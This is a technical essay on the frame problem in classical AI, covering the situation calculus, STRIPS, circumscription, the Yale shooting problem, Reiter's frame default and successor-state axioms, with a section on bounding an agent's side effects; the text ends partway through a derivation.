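# The frame problem in classical AI and what it teaches about bounding an agent's effects

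## The telephone-book example and the problem it exposed

The frame problem in artificial intelligence is how to give a program the facts about what an action does not change without listing them. A program that reasons in formal logic needs these facts as well as the action's effects, and someone must either write both down or find a principle that supplies them. Most actions leave nearly everything as it was, so the list of non-effects is enormous, and almost every item on it is too obvious to be worth stating.

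McCarthy and Hayes (1969) named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a machine that holds its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and decides what to do by proving that a course of action achieves its goal. Logicians worked on the problem for decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical version as "more-or-less solved". Philosophers took up a wider version, about how any thinker can tell which facts bear on a decision. People who give a machine a job usually want it to do the job and leave everything else alone, and a theory of what actions leave unchanged would help with only part of that.

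### Situations, fluents and a plan to make a telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes asked only whether a machine's knowledge would be enough to prove that a given plan works, setting aside how it would find the plan. They imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me". The experimenter presents a proof step by step, and the program checks it. The program acts once the proof establishes that it should.

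The language they built for such proofs, the situation calculus, has a small number of parts. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program holds only some facts about it. A *fluent* is a property that can change from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining at a place or whether a person has a certain object. The expression *result(p, a, s)* stands for the situation that comes about when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*. With these one can write an *effect axiom*, a formula for what an action changes. One of their examples concerns opening a safe with a key. With the symbols renamed for legibility, it reads:

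```
at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe)
    → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))
```

In words, if *p* is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from *p* unlocking it with that key.

In the telephone example, person *p* wants to talk to person *q*. The plan is to look up *q*'s number in the telephone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down seven premises that appear to be enough, with *s0* as the starting situation.

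1. In *s0*, *p* has the telephone book.
2. In *s0*, the book lists *q*.
3. In any situation, if *p* has the book and the book lists *q*, then after *p* looks *q* up, *p*'s idea of *q*'s number is *q*'s number.
4. In any situation, if *q* is at home and *p* has a telephone, then after *p* dials *q*'s number, *p* and *q* are in conversation.
5. In *s0*, *q* is at home.
6. The object named Telephone is a telephone.
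7. In *s0*, *p* has Telephone.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 establish that in *s1*, the situation after the lookup, *p* has the right number in mind, so dialling the number he has in mind is dialling *q*'s number. Premise 4 would then finish the proof, but using it in *s1* requires knowing that *q* is at home in *s1*, that *p* has Telephone in *s1*, and that Telephone is a telephone. Premise 6 establishes the last of these, because it does not mention a situation and so holds in all of them. Premises 5 and 7 establish the other two only for *s0*, and the proof cannot be completed because no premise connects them to *s1*.

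The premises allow the telephone to disappear, though they don't imply that it does. A proof that it stays where it was would have to hold in every case that fits the premises, including one in which opening a telephone book makes telephones vanish.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by enlarging premise 3. In the new version, if *q* is at some place *y* and *p* has some object *x*, then after the lookup *q* is still at *y*, *p* still has *x*, and *p* knows the number. Put *q*'s home for *y* and Telephone for *x*, and premise 4 now applies in *s1*. The conclusion follows. The additions are *frame axioms*, formulas saying that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. Taken out of the enlarged premise and written alone, the one about possessions reads:

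```
has(p, x, s) → has(p, x, result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s))
```

McCarthy and Hayes called the additions "quite ad hoc". The axiom about *q*'s whereabouts in effect assumes that *q* will not leave home while *p* is looking up the number, which is not a fact about telephone books. In the repaired premise, the formula for being listed also no longer refers to a situation, perhaps by mistake. Read literally, this means that no action can ever change the directory's contents.

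### Counting the frame axioms

Two extra clauses are manageable, but the number needed grows as actions and fluents are added. The telephone example has two actions (looking up and dialling) and, on a simple count, four fluents that matter: where *q* is, what *p* has, what number *p* has in mind, and whether the two are in conversation. That makes eight pairs of an action and a fluent. Looking up changes the number in mind and dialling changes the conversation, so each of the other six pairs needs a frame axiom. Adding a third action, hanging up, which only ends the conversation, requires three more.

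McCarthy and Hayes reckoned that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write down *mn* such conditions. The exact figure excludes the pairs where the action changes the fluent, but these are a small share in any domain of realistic size. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 fluents has 10,000 pairs. If each action changes four fluents, 200 of those pairs are effects and the other 9,800 need frame axioms. If the designer later adds a fluent for whether the kettle is hot, he has to decide for each of the 50 actions whether it changes that fluent.

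Frame axioms can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of two actions, painting an object and moving it. The natural frame axioms are that painting an object doesn't change its position and moving it doesn't change its colour, but the second is false if someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

We would like instead to have a single general rule that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. This rule is called the *law of inertia*. Classical logic cannot express it, because adding a premise in classical logic never takes a conclusion away. A rule with an open-ended set of exceptions must allow conclusions to be withdrawn. For example, we should no longer conclude that an object is still red once we learn that it has been painted another color. Non-monotonic logics, which permit such withdrawals, came later and had a rough start. Lifschitz's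 *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes how one version of the rule, which Raymond Reiter proposed in 1980, was viewed with suspicion for years before it was vindicated.

McCarthy and Hayes partly anticipated this, noticing that the effect axioms in their example have exceptions too. Someone may have torn out the page with *q*'s number, or inked over it; *p* may be blind; the telephone system may be out of order. One can always think of another exception, so excluding them one at a time is hopeless. They sketched an operator, *normally*, that would let a program conclude that the call will probably succeed unless it has a statement to the contrary, and they thought the same approach might replace many frame axioms. They also warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

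### Naming only what changes

Their first suggestion was simpler, and it is where the word "frame" comes from. Attach a number of fluents to a *frame*, describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that all the others stay as they were. The model here was the assignment statement in ALGOL, a programming language of the time. When a program executes *x := 5*, the variable *x* changes and no other variable does. Nobody writes axioms to that effect, because it is part of what assignment means. McCarthy and Hayes proposed to treat *p*'s going from *x* to *y* in the same way:

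```
location(p) := tryfor(y, x)
```

The function *tryfor* has the value *y* if *p* can get there and *x* if something blocks the way. McCarthy and Hayes immediately noticed a complication. Components of a situation that vary independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others, so changing one also changes another. They mentioned a possible remedy but did not pursue it.

A group at the Stanford Research Institute turned this sort of idea into a working planner. Their robot, Shakey, was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. The institute already had a planner by Cordell Green that used the situation calculus and a general theorem prover, and Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, explained why they wanted something else. Green's system needed special axioms for every relation an operator leaves alone. For the operator *goto*,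 which moves the robot, one of them was:

```
OBJECT(u, s) ∧ AT(u, x, s) → AT(u, x, goto′(y, z, s))
```

That is, objects stay put when the robot moves. Somebody has to write this axiom, and the theorem prover then has to use it. After each *goto* that the planner considers, the prover may have to prove again that box B has not moved, if the plan depends on B's position. Frame axioms therefore take work to write and more work to apply at every step of the search.

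STRIPS (the name stands for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) avoids both. It represents the world as a set of formulas. Each action comes with a precondition and two lists, which Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, defined as follows. On the *delete list* go the formulas that might no longer be true after the action. On the *add list* go the formulas that might not have been true before and are true now. Any formula on neither list carries over. In the compact notation that planning researchers use today, which Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, set out before building on it, a state *s* is the set of fluents that are true, every fluent outside the set counts as false, and an action *a* produces the new state

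```
s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),   provided that Pre(a) ⊆ s
```

If some precondition is missing from *s*, the action has no result at all.

Suppose the robot is at place *b* together with box B, while box C is at place *c*. In the notation of the STRIPS papers, ATR gives the position of the robot and AT the position of an object:

```
s = { ATR(b), AT(B, b), AT(C, c) }
```

The robot pushes B from *b* to a place *k*. The action *push(B, b, k)* has these lists:

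```
Pre = { ATR(b), AT(B, b) }
Del = { ATR(b), AT(B, b) }
Add = { ATR(k), AT(B, k) }
```

Both preconditions are in *s*, so the action is possible. Taking away the delete list leaves { AT(C, c) }. Putting in the add list gives

```
s′ = { AT(C, c), ATR(k), AT(B, k) }
```

Box C is still at *c*, and no axiom was needed to keep it there. If *s* had held another three hundred formulas about walls and doors, the calculation would have been the same length. Nilsson and Fikes relied on this to store states compactly. A robot's initial world model might contain hundreds of formulas, so instead of copying them all for every state in the search, STRIPS kept one copy and recorded each later state as short lists of additions to the original and deletions from it.

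STRIPS did not quite solve the problem as McCarthy and Hayes had posed it. They wanted to prove what an action leaves unchanged. STRIPS uses its theorem prover only within a single state, to check preconditions and goals, and computes the next state with a procedure outside the logic. For building plans, the benefits of this approach far outweighed the loss of those proofs.

### What the update rule takes for granted

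The rule is correct when the add and delete lists are complete, but complete lists are hard to write. Suppose that box B1 is at *a* and box B2 is just beside it. The model may contain a derived formula, NEXTTO(B1, B2). When the robot pushes B1 across the room, that formula becomes false, though the description of pushing mentions only the positions of the robot and the box. Fikes and Nilsson admitted that a designer may be unable to name every formula that belongs on a delete list. They therefore treated some predicates as primitive, including AT and ATR, required complete delete lists only for those, and attached to every derived formula the primitive ones on which it depends. The system then deletes NEXTTO(B1, B2) when either box moves. This works for facts that the system has derived, but not for an indirect effect that nobody has recorded as a dependency, such as a spoon moving with the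 teacup it is standing in.

The rule also assumes a fixed vocabulary. A state is a subset of a finite set of fluents that the designer chose beforehand. If pushing a box scratches the floor and no fluent represents scratches, *s′* can be correct on every fluent and still omit the damage.

The rule also leaves no room for any other source of change. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) listed the restrictions: only one action happens at a time, nothing changes except through the planned actions, and each action is in effect instantaneous. Under these restrictions, *q* cannot walk out of the door unprompted; he stays at home because the model contains no action of *p*'s that moves him. Fikes and Nilsson called their own answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and credited Lifschitz with the satisfactory formal account that came many years later.

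The real Shakey did not operate under these restrictions. When it carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the model, the machinery, or both. So the group added an execution monitor. For each point in the plan, it computed a "kernel", the set of sentences that must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each step, the monitor checked whether the goal already held, then whether the kernel before the plan's final step held, and so on backwards. It resumed the plan from the first true kernel it found, and called for a new plan if it found none. This let the robot skip steps that luck had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed.

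Fikes and Nilsson observed that an exact match between the expected and the actual state was neither likely nor needed, because most aspects of a situation do not affect whether a plan succeeds. That is right for a monitor whose purpose is to get the plan finished. It also means that if Shakey had knocked over a lamp on its way to a box, the monitor would not have responded unless a later step depended on the lamp.

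### What will not change and what must not

A frame axiom predicts that a particular action will leave a particular fluent unchanged. The lamp's owner, however, requires the lamp to stay upright whatever the robot does. The prediction and the requirement can look identical when written down, but the telephone-book example shows how different they are.

McCarthy and Hayes listed a torn-out page among the accidents that might spoil *p*'s lookup. Suppose instead that *p* tears out the page deliberately, because the telephone is upstairs, *p* has a poor memory for numbers, and taking the page along is easiest. A careful designer describes the action in full. Its precondition is that *p* has the book and *q* is listed in it. Its add list contains the facts that *p* has the page and knows the number. Its delete list removes the book's entries for all three hundred subscribers on that page, including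 *q*.

The model now contains two plans that end in conversation. *p* can look up the number and dial, or tear out the page and dial. The model predicts the effects of both correctly. After the page is torn out, *q* is still at home and *p* still has the telephone, by the law of inertia, and three hundred entries are gone, as specified in the delete list. These predictions contain no error for a better solution to the frame problem to correct. But if the book belongs to a public library, the second plan is unacceptable, and nothing in the update rule excludes it.

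A *frame condition* rules the plan out by requiring everything outside a stated set to stay unchanged. That set, the *scope of change*, contains the things the task permits the agent to alter. For this errand it might contain *p*'s knowledge of the number and the state of the telephone line. The book is outside the set, so for every subscriber *r*, the book must list *r* at the end if and only if it did at the start. As a frame axiom about tearing out pages, that sentence would be false, and the designer should remove it. But a frame condition states a requirement, so the designer should keep the sentence and reject the plan that violates it.

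Klassen and McIlraith define a *side effect* as any change in a fluent's value that the goal did not specify. The plan with the torn page has 302 side effects: three hundred lost entries, *p*'s possession of the page, and *p*'s knowledge of the number. The ordinary lookup has only the last of these, and a librarian would not object to it. Whether a side effect falls inside or outside the scope of change depends on what the people concerned want, and cannot be determined from the physical facts alone.

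The requirement still depends on the prediction, because an agent that plans ahead can check the frame condition only against the states its model predicts. Suppose the designer imposes the condition but forgets to put the other 299 subscribers on the delete list, and the library has agreed to give up *q*'s own entry. The update rule carries the 299 entries forward intact, so the plan passes the check and *p* tears out the page that contains them.

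## The Yale shooting example: circumscription and inertia defaults

The law of inertia needs a logic that can withdraw conclusions, which classical logic cannot do. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy traced this to the form of a classical proof, a sequence of sentences in which each is a premise or follows from earlier ones. If we add premises, the old sequence is still a proof. So if some set of facts proves that the telephone stays in the hall, the same facts plus "a burglar took the telephone" also prove it, and we get a contradiction instead of a corrected belief.

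Ruling out the exceptions in advance does not help, as McCarthy illustrated with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. If you exclude bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and when you tell him the answer, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to add a sentence saying that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People don't need such a sentence, and he wanted a form of reasoning that would not need it either.

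### Assuming only what the axioms force

His answer was circumscription. To circumscribe a predicate *P* is to assume that the only things that have *P* are those we can show to have it. If *P* is "prevents the use of the boat", and nothing we know implies that there is a leak or a missing oar, we conclude that the boat is usable. If we later learn of a leak, we withdraw the conclusion.

The exact definition uses the notion of a model. A *model* of some axioms is a completely specified way for things to be in which all the axioms are true. A sentence follows classically if it is true in every model. A model is *minimal* in *P* if no other model agrees with it about everything else while making *P* true of only some of the things that have *P* in the first. The conclusions we want from circumscription are the sentences true in every minimal model. McCarthy also gave a formula to add to the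 axioms. Writing *A(P)* for the axioms and *Φ* for any candidate replacement for *P*, it is:

```
A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))  →  ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))
```

If the axioms still hold when *Φ* replaces *P*, and everything with *Φ* also has *P*, then everything with *P* also has *Φ*. So no strictly smaller predicate can replace *P* in the axioms and keep them true.

If the axiom is that A, B and C are blocks, circumscribing "block" lets us conclude that they are the only blocks. That conclusion no longer follows if we add that D is a block. In McCarthy's second example, the only axiom is that A is a block or B is a block. This has two minimal models, one where A is the only block and one where B is. Neither is smaller than the other, so we can conclude that one of the two is the only block, but not which one.

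McCarthy's 1984 draft of *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* proposed expressing defaults of every sort with a single predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". An object cannot fly unless it is abnormal in a certain respect. Birds are abnormal in that respect, and a bird can fly unless it is abnormal in a second one, as ostriches and penguins are. McCarthy called these respects aspects, and he separated them so that a bird with abnormal flying ability would not count as abnormal in everything. Circumscribing *ab* then makes things as normal as the axioms permit.

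The designer also has to choose which other predicates may vary while *ab* shrinks. McCarthy let "flies" vary because he wanted to find out what flies. But he noticed that if "bird", "ostrich", "penguin" and "canary" may vary too, his axioms lead to the conclusion that there are no birds, because a world without birds has fewer abnormalities.

Applied to change, the scheme needs one axiom for all fluents and all events:

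```
holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

If fluent *f* holds in situation *s*, and *f* is not abnormal with respect to event *e* in *s*, then *f* still holds after *e*. The designer adds an abnormality for each fluent an event changes, such as being awake when one goes to sleep, and circumscription is supposed to keep everything else the same. This one axiom would replace the household robot's 9,800 frame axioms. McCarthy tried it on blocks that a program could move and paint, and he hoped that painting a block would leave all the positions unchanged in every minimal model. As Lifschitz recounts, McCarthy's hope was wrong, and a much smaller example exposed the fault.

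### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott introduced the example at Yale in their 1986 paper *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. They complained that logicians were studying the technical properties of non-monotonic logics while people with practical problems used default rules by intuition, and that hardly anyone checked whether the logics gave the conclusions the axioms' writers intended. To check this themselves, they wrote down a problem with an obvious answer and worked out what followed from the axioms.

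It involves a gun and one person, whom later writers call Fred. There are four axioms, given here in the notation used above:

```
1.  holds(alive, s0)
2.  holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3.  holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4.  holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Under the first three axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his being alive. The fourth axiom is McCarthy's. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots, resulting in situations *s1*, *s2* and *s3* respectively. The wait represents time in which nothing of interest happens, and no axiom mentions it.

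Without circumscription, we can infer only that Fred is alive in *s0* and the gun is loaded in *s1*. To infer more, we have to assume that particular things are normal, and Hanks and McDermott found that the result depends on which assumptions we make first.

We reason forward in time from the start. Nothing forces loading to be abnormal for *alive*, so we assume it is normal, and Fred is alive in *s1*. Nothing forces waiting to be abnormal for *alive* or *loaded*, so we assume it is normal for both, and Fred is still alive and the gun still loaded in *s2*. By axiom 3, shooting is then abnormal for *alive*, and Fred is dead in *s3*.

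Next, we can start at the end and work backward. Nothing so far forces shooting in *s2* to be abnormal for *alive*, so we assume it is normal. By axiom 3, shooting would have been abnormal if the gun had been loaded, so the gun was not loaded in *s2*. But it was loaded in *s1*, by axiom 2. It must therefore have become unloaded during the wait, which makes waiting abnormal for *loaded*. Everything else can be normal, and Fred survives.

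| | Fred dies | Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| *s0*, at the start | alive | alive |
| *s1*, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| *s2*, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| *s3*, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | shooting, for *alive* | waiting, for *loaded* |

The gun is loaded in *s1*. Either waiting is abnormal for *loaded*, or the gun is still loaded in *s2* and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for *alive*. Every model therefore has at least one of these two abnormalities, and each column of the table has exactly one. (We count only the three events that happen, though the axioms also imply abnormalities in situations that never come about here, such as shooting straight after loading.) Neither column's abnormality includes the other's, so both models are minimal, just as "A is the only block" and "B is the only block" were. We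 can conclude that Fred is alive in *s2*, but not whether he is alive in *s3*.

The backward construction works because axiom 3 is a classical implication and can be used in reverse. If a loaded gun makes the shot abnormal, then a normal shot means that the gun was not loaded. That inference would be sensible if somebody had watched Fred walk away. But his survival here is only an assumption, made because the axioms had not yet ruled it out, and the conclusion that the gun was not loaded follows from that assumption.

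Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with another way of representing time, so the problem was not specific to circumscription. The two outcomes surprised them because they knew of rival outcomes mainly from theories with rival rules. In the stock example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The shooting example has a single default, that things are normal, but two uses of it conflict. If we assume that the wait was normal, we can derive that the shot was not, and vice versa.

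From this they drew a broad conclusion: the logics they had examined were "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning.

### Putting changes off as long as possible

On their analysis, the intended history is the one we get by assuming normality for the earliest events first, so that abnormality comes as late as possible. They credited this idea, *chronological minimality*, to Yoav Shoham, who was building a logic around it. Lifschitz had meanwhile extended circumscription so that a designer could specify the order in which to minimise.

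In the same year, Kautz defined the preference precisely in *The Logic of Persistence*. In his version, Fred (whom Kautz calls John) is alive and the gun is loaded at instant 1, someone fires it at instant 3, and firing a loaded gun makes both *alive* and *loaded* false at the next instant. Kautz ranked models by when fluents stop holding. One model is at least as good as another if every such change in the first either also occurs in the second or comes later than some change that occurs only in the second.

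Compare the wanted history with the one in which the gun comes unloaded at instant 3 and Fred survives. Both changes in the wanted history come at instant 4, after an unloading that the wanted history does not contain, so the wanted history is at least as good. The other history is not at least as good as the wanted one, because its unloading at instant 3 does not occur in the wanted history, which has no earlier change to excuse it. The wanted history is therefore strictly better, so we conclude that Fred dies.

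Kautz then gave a counterexample to his own proposal. He parks his car in the morning, and at instant 1000 he learns that it is gone. His proposal ranks the latest possible change highest, so it supports the conclusion that the car was still in the car park at instant 999. He has no reason to believe this, because someone could have stolen the car five minutes after he left it.

In the gun example, we know the events and reason forward to their results. Causes come before their effects, so going through the events in order of time gives the right answer. The car example instead requires reasoning back from a known result to an event that nobody saw, and preferring a later time for that event is arbitrary. Kautz concluded that persistence would need a richer theory of causation.

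Some fluents should also not persist for long, even when nobody has observed an interruption. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. McCarthy addressed cases like this in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), a reply to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott. Night normally lasts until dawn, and he thought it better to include such definite knowledge in the default for night than to treat every dawn as an abnormality.

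Hanks and McDermott had a more basic objection to repairs of this type. Circumscription was originally attractive because one simple operation, the same for every problem, was supposed to yield the right conclusions. If a designer must first decide by other means which histories he wants, and then find a complicated axiom that selects them, his decision is the real theory and the axiom adds little. They thought circumscription axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

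### Minimising causes, and Baker's method

McCarthy thought Hanks and McDermott had concluded far too much from one example. He denied that circumscription needs a unique minimal model. A database with the rules about Quakers and Republicans should leave open whether Nixon is a pacifist, and it can still yield the right answer about people who are only one or the other. This is a fair defence in Nixon's case, but McCarthy acknowledged that it does not help with Fred. He argued that a definite negative result would have to identify some general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. He did not rule out that all three logics could handle the example with different axioms, perhaps ones that treat causes as objects.

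Others soon took up that suggestion. By 1989 Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, could cite at least seven papers with proposed solutions. Among the people they cited were Brian Haugh and Lifschitz, who had each worked out in 1987 a way to minimise causes instead of changes. In a simple version, the designer states outright what each event can cause:

```
causes(load, loaded, true)
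causes(shoot, alive, false)       (takes effect only if the gun is loaded)
```

A general law adds that a fluent changes only when an event that causes the change occurs and the conditions for it to take effect hold. We then circumscribe *causes*. In the history where the gun comes unloaded, waiting must cause guns to unload, which is one more cause than the axioms require. Under the abnormality axioms, Fred's survival offset the abnormality of the gun unloading by removing the abnormality of the shot. Here his survival removes no cause, because the axiom that shooting with a loaded gun causes death holds whether or not anyone dies. The intended history, in which Fred dies, therefore has the smaller set of causes.

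This is a better diagnosis than the preference for lateness, since it rejects the spontaneous unloading for the reason a person would give, that waiting doesn't unload guns. It still handles the stolen car badly. If waiting is the only event in the theory and the car has gone by instant 1000, then waiting must cause cars to disappear. An event that has this effect has it every time, so the car must have been gone after the first instant, whereas the preference for lateness put the theft at the last possible moment. The error arises because the theory contains no event that could be a theft. The approach also requires a designer to write every effect in causal form, which becomes awkward when one effect brings about another.

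Baker's *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus* (1991) solves the problem by changing what may vary during the minimisation. It keeps *ab* and adds neither an order in time nor a list of causes. In the scheme that Hanks and McDermott tested, the models compared differ in which fluents hold in *s2*, the situation after the wait. Baker fixed which fluents hold in each situation and let the models differ in which situation an event leads to. He also added an axiom that every consistent combination of fluents occurs in some situation, even if no one brings it about.

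The added axiom removes the unwanted history, in which waiting in *s1* leads to a situation where the gun is not loaded. By that axiom, a model of this history also contains a situation *u* in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. If we change the model only so that waiting in *s1* leads to *u*, the wait is no longer abnormal. Shooting in *u* is abnormal for *alive*, but it was before the change too, because the gun was already loaded in *u* and axiom 3 covers every situation. The change removes one abnormality and adds none, so the original model was not minimal.

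In the original example, unloading the gun seemed to avoid an abnormality because the comparison included only the shot that was actually fired. Baker's axiom adds all the shots that someone might have fired, and changing what happens during the wait cannot avoid those. The axiom is easy to write down for the shooting example, but in general it requires more complex logic, with a circumscription of its own and a third-order formula, which quantifies over properties of properties.

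### Reiter's frame default

Reiter had published a rule written specifically for persistence in 1980, six years before Hanks and McDermott's paper. His default logic adds to the axioms some rules of inference with a consistency condition, marked *M*. The frame default is one of these:

```
R(x, s)  :  M R(x, f(x, s))
───────────────────────────
       R(x, f(x, s))
```

If *x* has property *R* in situation *s*, and it is consistent to assume that *x* still has *R* after action *f*, then we conclude that it does. This rule is circular, because what is consistent depends on what else the defaults let us conclude. Reiter dealt with this by guessing a set of conclusions *E* and then checking it. We use *E* only to decide which consistency conditions are met, then derive everything that follows from the axioms and the permitted rules. If the result is exactly *E*, then *E* is an *extension* of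 the theory. On the cautious reading, a sentence follows from the theory if it belongs to every extension.

Ten years later Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined a simpler language for defaults of this kind, in which every premise and conclusion is a single fact or the negation of one. The good guesses are called *answer sets*. For numbered times, the frame default becomes:

```
holds(F, T+1)  ←  holds(F, T), not ¬holds(F, T+1)
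```

There are two kinds of negation in this line. The sign ¬ means "false", and *not* means "there is no way to derive". So *F* holds at the next time if it holds now and we cannot derive that it will be false. A twin rule carries false fluents forward in the same way. The shooting example needs only two more rules and a few facts:

```
holds(alive, 0)
occurs(load, 0)    occurs(wait, 1)    occurs(shoot, 2)

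holds(loaded, T+1)   ←  occurs(load, T)
¬holds(alive, T+1)   ←  occurs(shoot, T), holds(loaded, T)
```

The gun is loaded at time 1, and the inertia rule lets us conclude that it is still loaded at time 2 unless we can derive that it is not. Only the twin rule could yield that, and it requires the gun to be already unloaded at time 1. So the gun is loaded at time 2, the shot kills Fred, and he is not alive at time 3. The inertia rule would have let us conclude that he stays alive, but its consistency condition fails because the shooting rule yields his death.

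The other history, in which the gun is not loaded at time 2 and Fred is alive at time 3, fails the check when used as a guess. As we just saw, no permitted rule lets us conclude that the gun is not loaded at time 2. Leaving the gun's state at that time out of the guess does not help, because inertia then applies and we conclude that the gun is still loaded. The program therefore has only one answer set, in which Fred dies.

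Much of this result depends on the rule for shooting, as well as the frame default, because the rule works in only one direction. It lets us derive Fred's death from a loaded gun and a shot, but doesn't let us derive anything about the gun from his survival. Suppose we keep Reiter's default but write the effect of shooting as a classical implication, so that a loaded gun at time 2 implies that Fred is not alive at time 3. If we guess that he survives, the default carries *alive* from time 0 to time 3, since each step is consistent with that guess. Using the implication in reverse, we then derive that the gun was not loaded at time 2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded. The guess passes its check, so the theory again allows the unwanted history.

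Lifschitz points out the change from implications to one-way rules, but he presents it as a by-product of the new notation, which does not allow implications among the facts.

### How the default lost and regained its reputation

According to Lifschitz, 1987 was a bad year for the frame default. Nobody had yet used it to describe a particular domain. Minimising change, a closely related approach, had failed on the Yale shooting example, and most people thought the failure applied to default logic too. But Hanks and McDermott had not tested Reiter's own rule, because their version in default logic kept McCarthy's *ab* and used a default to minimise it. No program was known to reason with defaults, so the matter was hard to settle by experiment. Several researchers had also begun to generate frame axioms mechanically from effect axioms, the approach behind successor-state axioms, and this seemed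 to make defaults unnecessary.

That year, several people noticed a connection between default logic and Prolog, a programming language built on rules. Prolog has an operator that succeeds when an attempt to prove something fails, and a rule that uses it works like one of Reiter's defaults. So programs that could reason with some default theories were available before Reiter published, but nobody had thought of using them for that purpose. The next step was software that finds all the answer sets of a program. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, dates this software to 1997.

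By 2001 engineers had applied the inertia rule above to the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, the set of jets that manoeuvred it in orbit. A program called the RCS Advisor checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. In one of the program's rules, the fluent is the signal on a wire, which keeps its value from one time to the next unless the program can derive that it doesn't. The designers preferred this rule to mechanically generated frame axioms because those could not easily accommodate the indirect effects that flipping a switch had throughout the system.

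Lifschitz calls the frame default "fully exonerated". He helped create answer sets, so he is not neutral, but the claim is easy to check on the shooting example, and it holds there. Default logic can represent the reasoning, contrary to what Hanks and McDermott claimed, once the axioms are changed, as McCarthy expected. But Hanks and McDermott were right that a general instruction to keep things normal had not been enough, and this matters more to a designer.

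### Fewest changes and the wrong history

The stolen car shows how much still depends on what a designer writes. If we give the inertia rule only the facts that the car is in the car park at time 1 and gone at time 1000, it keeps the car there through time 999, because nothing before time 1000 contradicts it. This is Kautz's bad conclusion again. The designer can fix this by including theft as an event that may or may not happen at any time, and by using the empty parking space as a test that every history has to pass. There is then one answer set for each time at which a single theft could have happened. In all of them the car is gone by time 1000, but the time of the theft varies, so the program concludes only that the car was stolen by then, which is all Kautz knew. The program can reach this conclusion only if somebody thought of thefts when choosing the events.

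A stricter count of changes would not solve the shooting example, because the trouble is more than a tie between two histories. In Kautz's version, where a shot also empties the gun, counting makes things worse. Two fluents stop holding in the history we want: the gun is no longer loaded and Fred is no longer alive. Only one stops holding in the history where the gun comes unloaded during the wait, so anyone who chose the history with the fewest changes would conclude that Fred survives. The question here is which history to believe, which is separate from whether an agent should act so as to change little.

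## The broken-vase example: successor-state axioms

Reiter's frame default works only in a logic that can withdraw conclusions. Eleven years after proposing it, Reiter published *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991), which gives a solution within classical logic. The designer lists everything that can change a fluent, assumes the list is complete, and puts the list and the assumption into a single formula called a *successor-state axiom*. Each fluent has its own axiom, which gives the exact conditions under which the fluent holds after any action.

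### Deriving the axiom for *broken*

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive the axiom for the fluent *broken*, starting from three effect axioms:

```
fragile(x)       →  broken(x, result(drop(r, x), s))
nextTo(b, x, s)  →  broken(x, result(explode(b), s))
¬broken(x, result(repair(r, x), s))
```

If *r* drops a fragile object *x*, then *x* is broken afterwards. If bomb *b* explodes while *x* is next to it, *x* is broken. After *r* repairs *x*, it is not broken. These axioms do not rule out a vase breaking when somebody opens a door. Ruling that out requires a frame axiom. Dropping needs one too, because an unbroken *x* stays unbroken when *r* drops *y* if *x* is a different object or is not fragile.

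The derivation begins by replacing the particular actions with a variable *a*. The sign ∃ means "for some".

```
(∃b  a = explode(b) ∧ nextTo(b, x, s))  ∨  (∃r  a = drop(r, x) ∧ fragile(x))
        →  broken(x, result(a, s))

(∃r  a = repair(r, x))  →  ¬broken(x, result(a, s))
```

The content is the same as before, but everything that breaks *x* now stands to the left of one arrow, and everything that mends it to the left of the other. Write *Breaks(x, a, s)* and *Mends(x, a)* for those two left-hand sides. The completeness assumption is that they cover every case in which *broken* changes:

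```
¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, result(a, s))  →  Breaks(x, a, s)
broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, result(a, s))  →  Mends(x, a)
```

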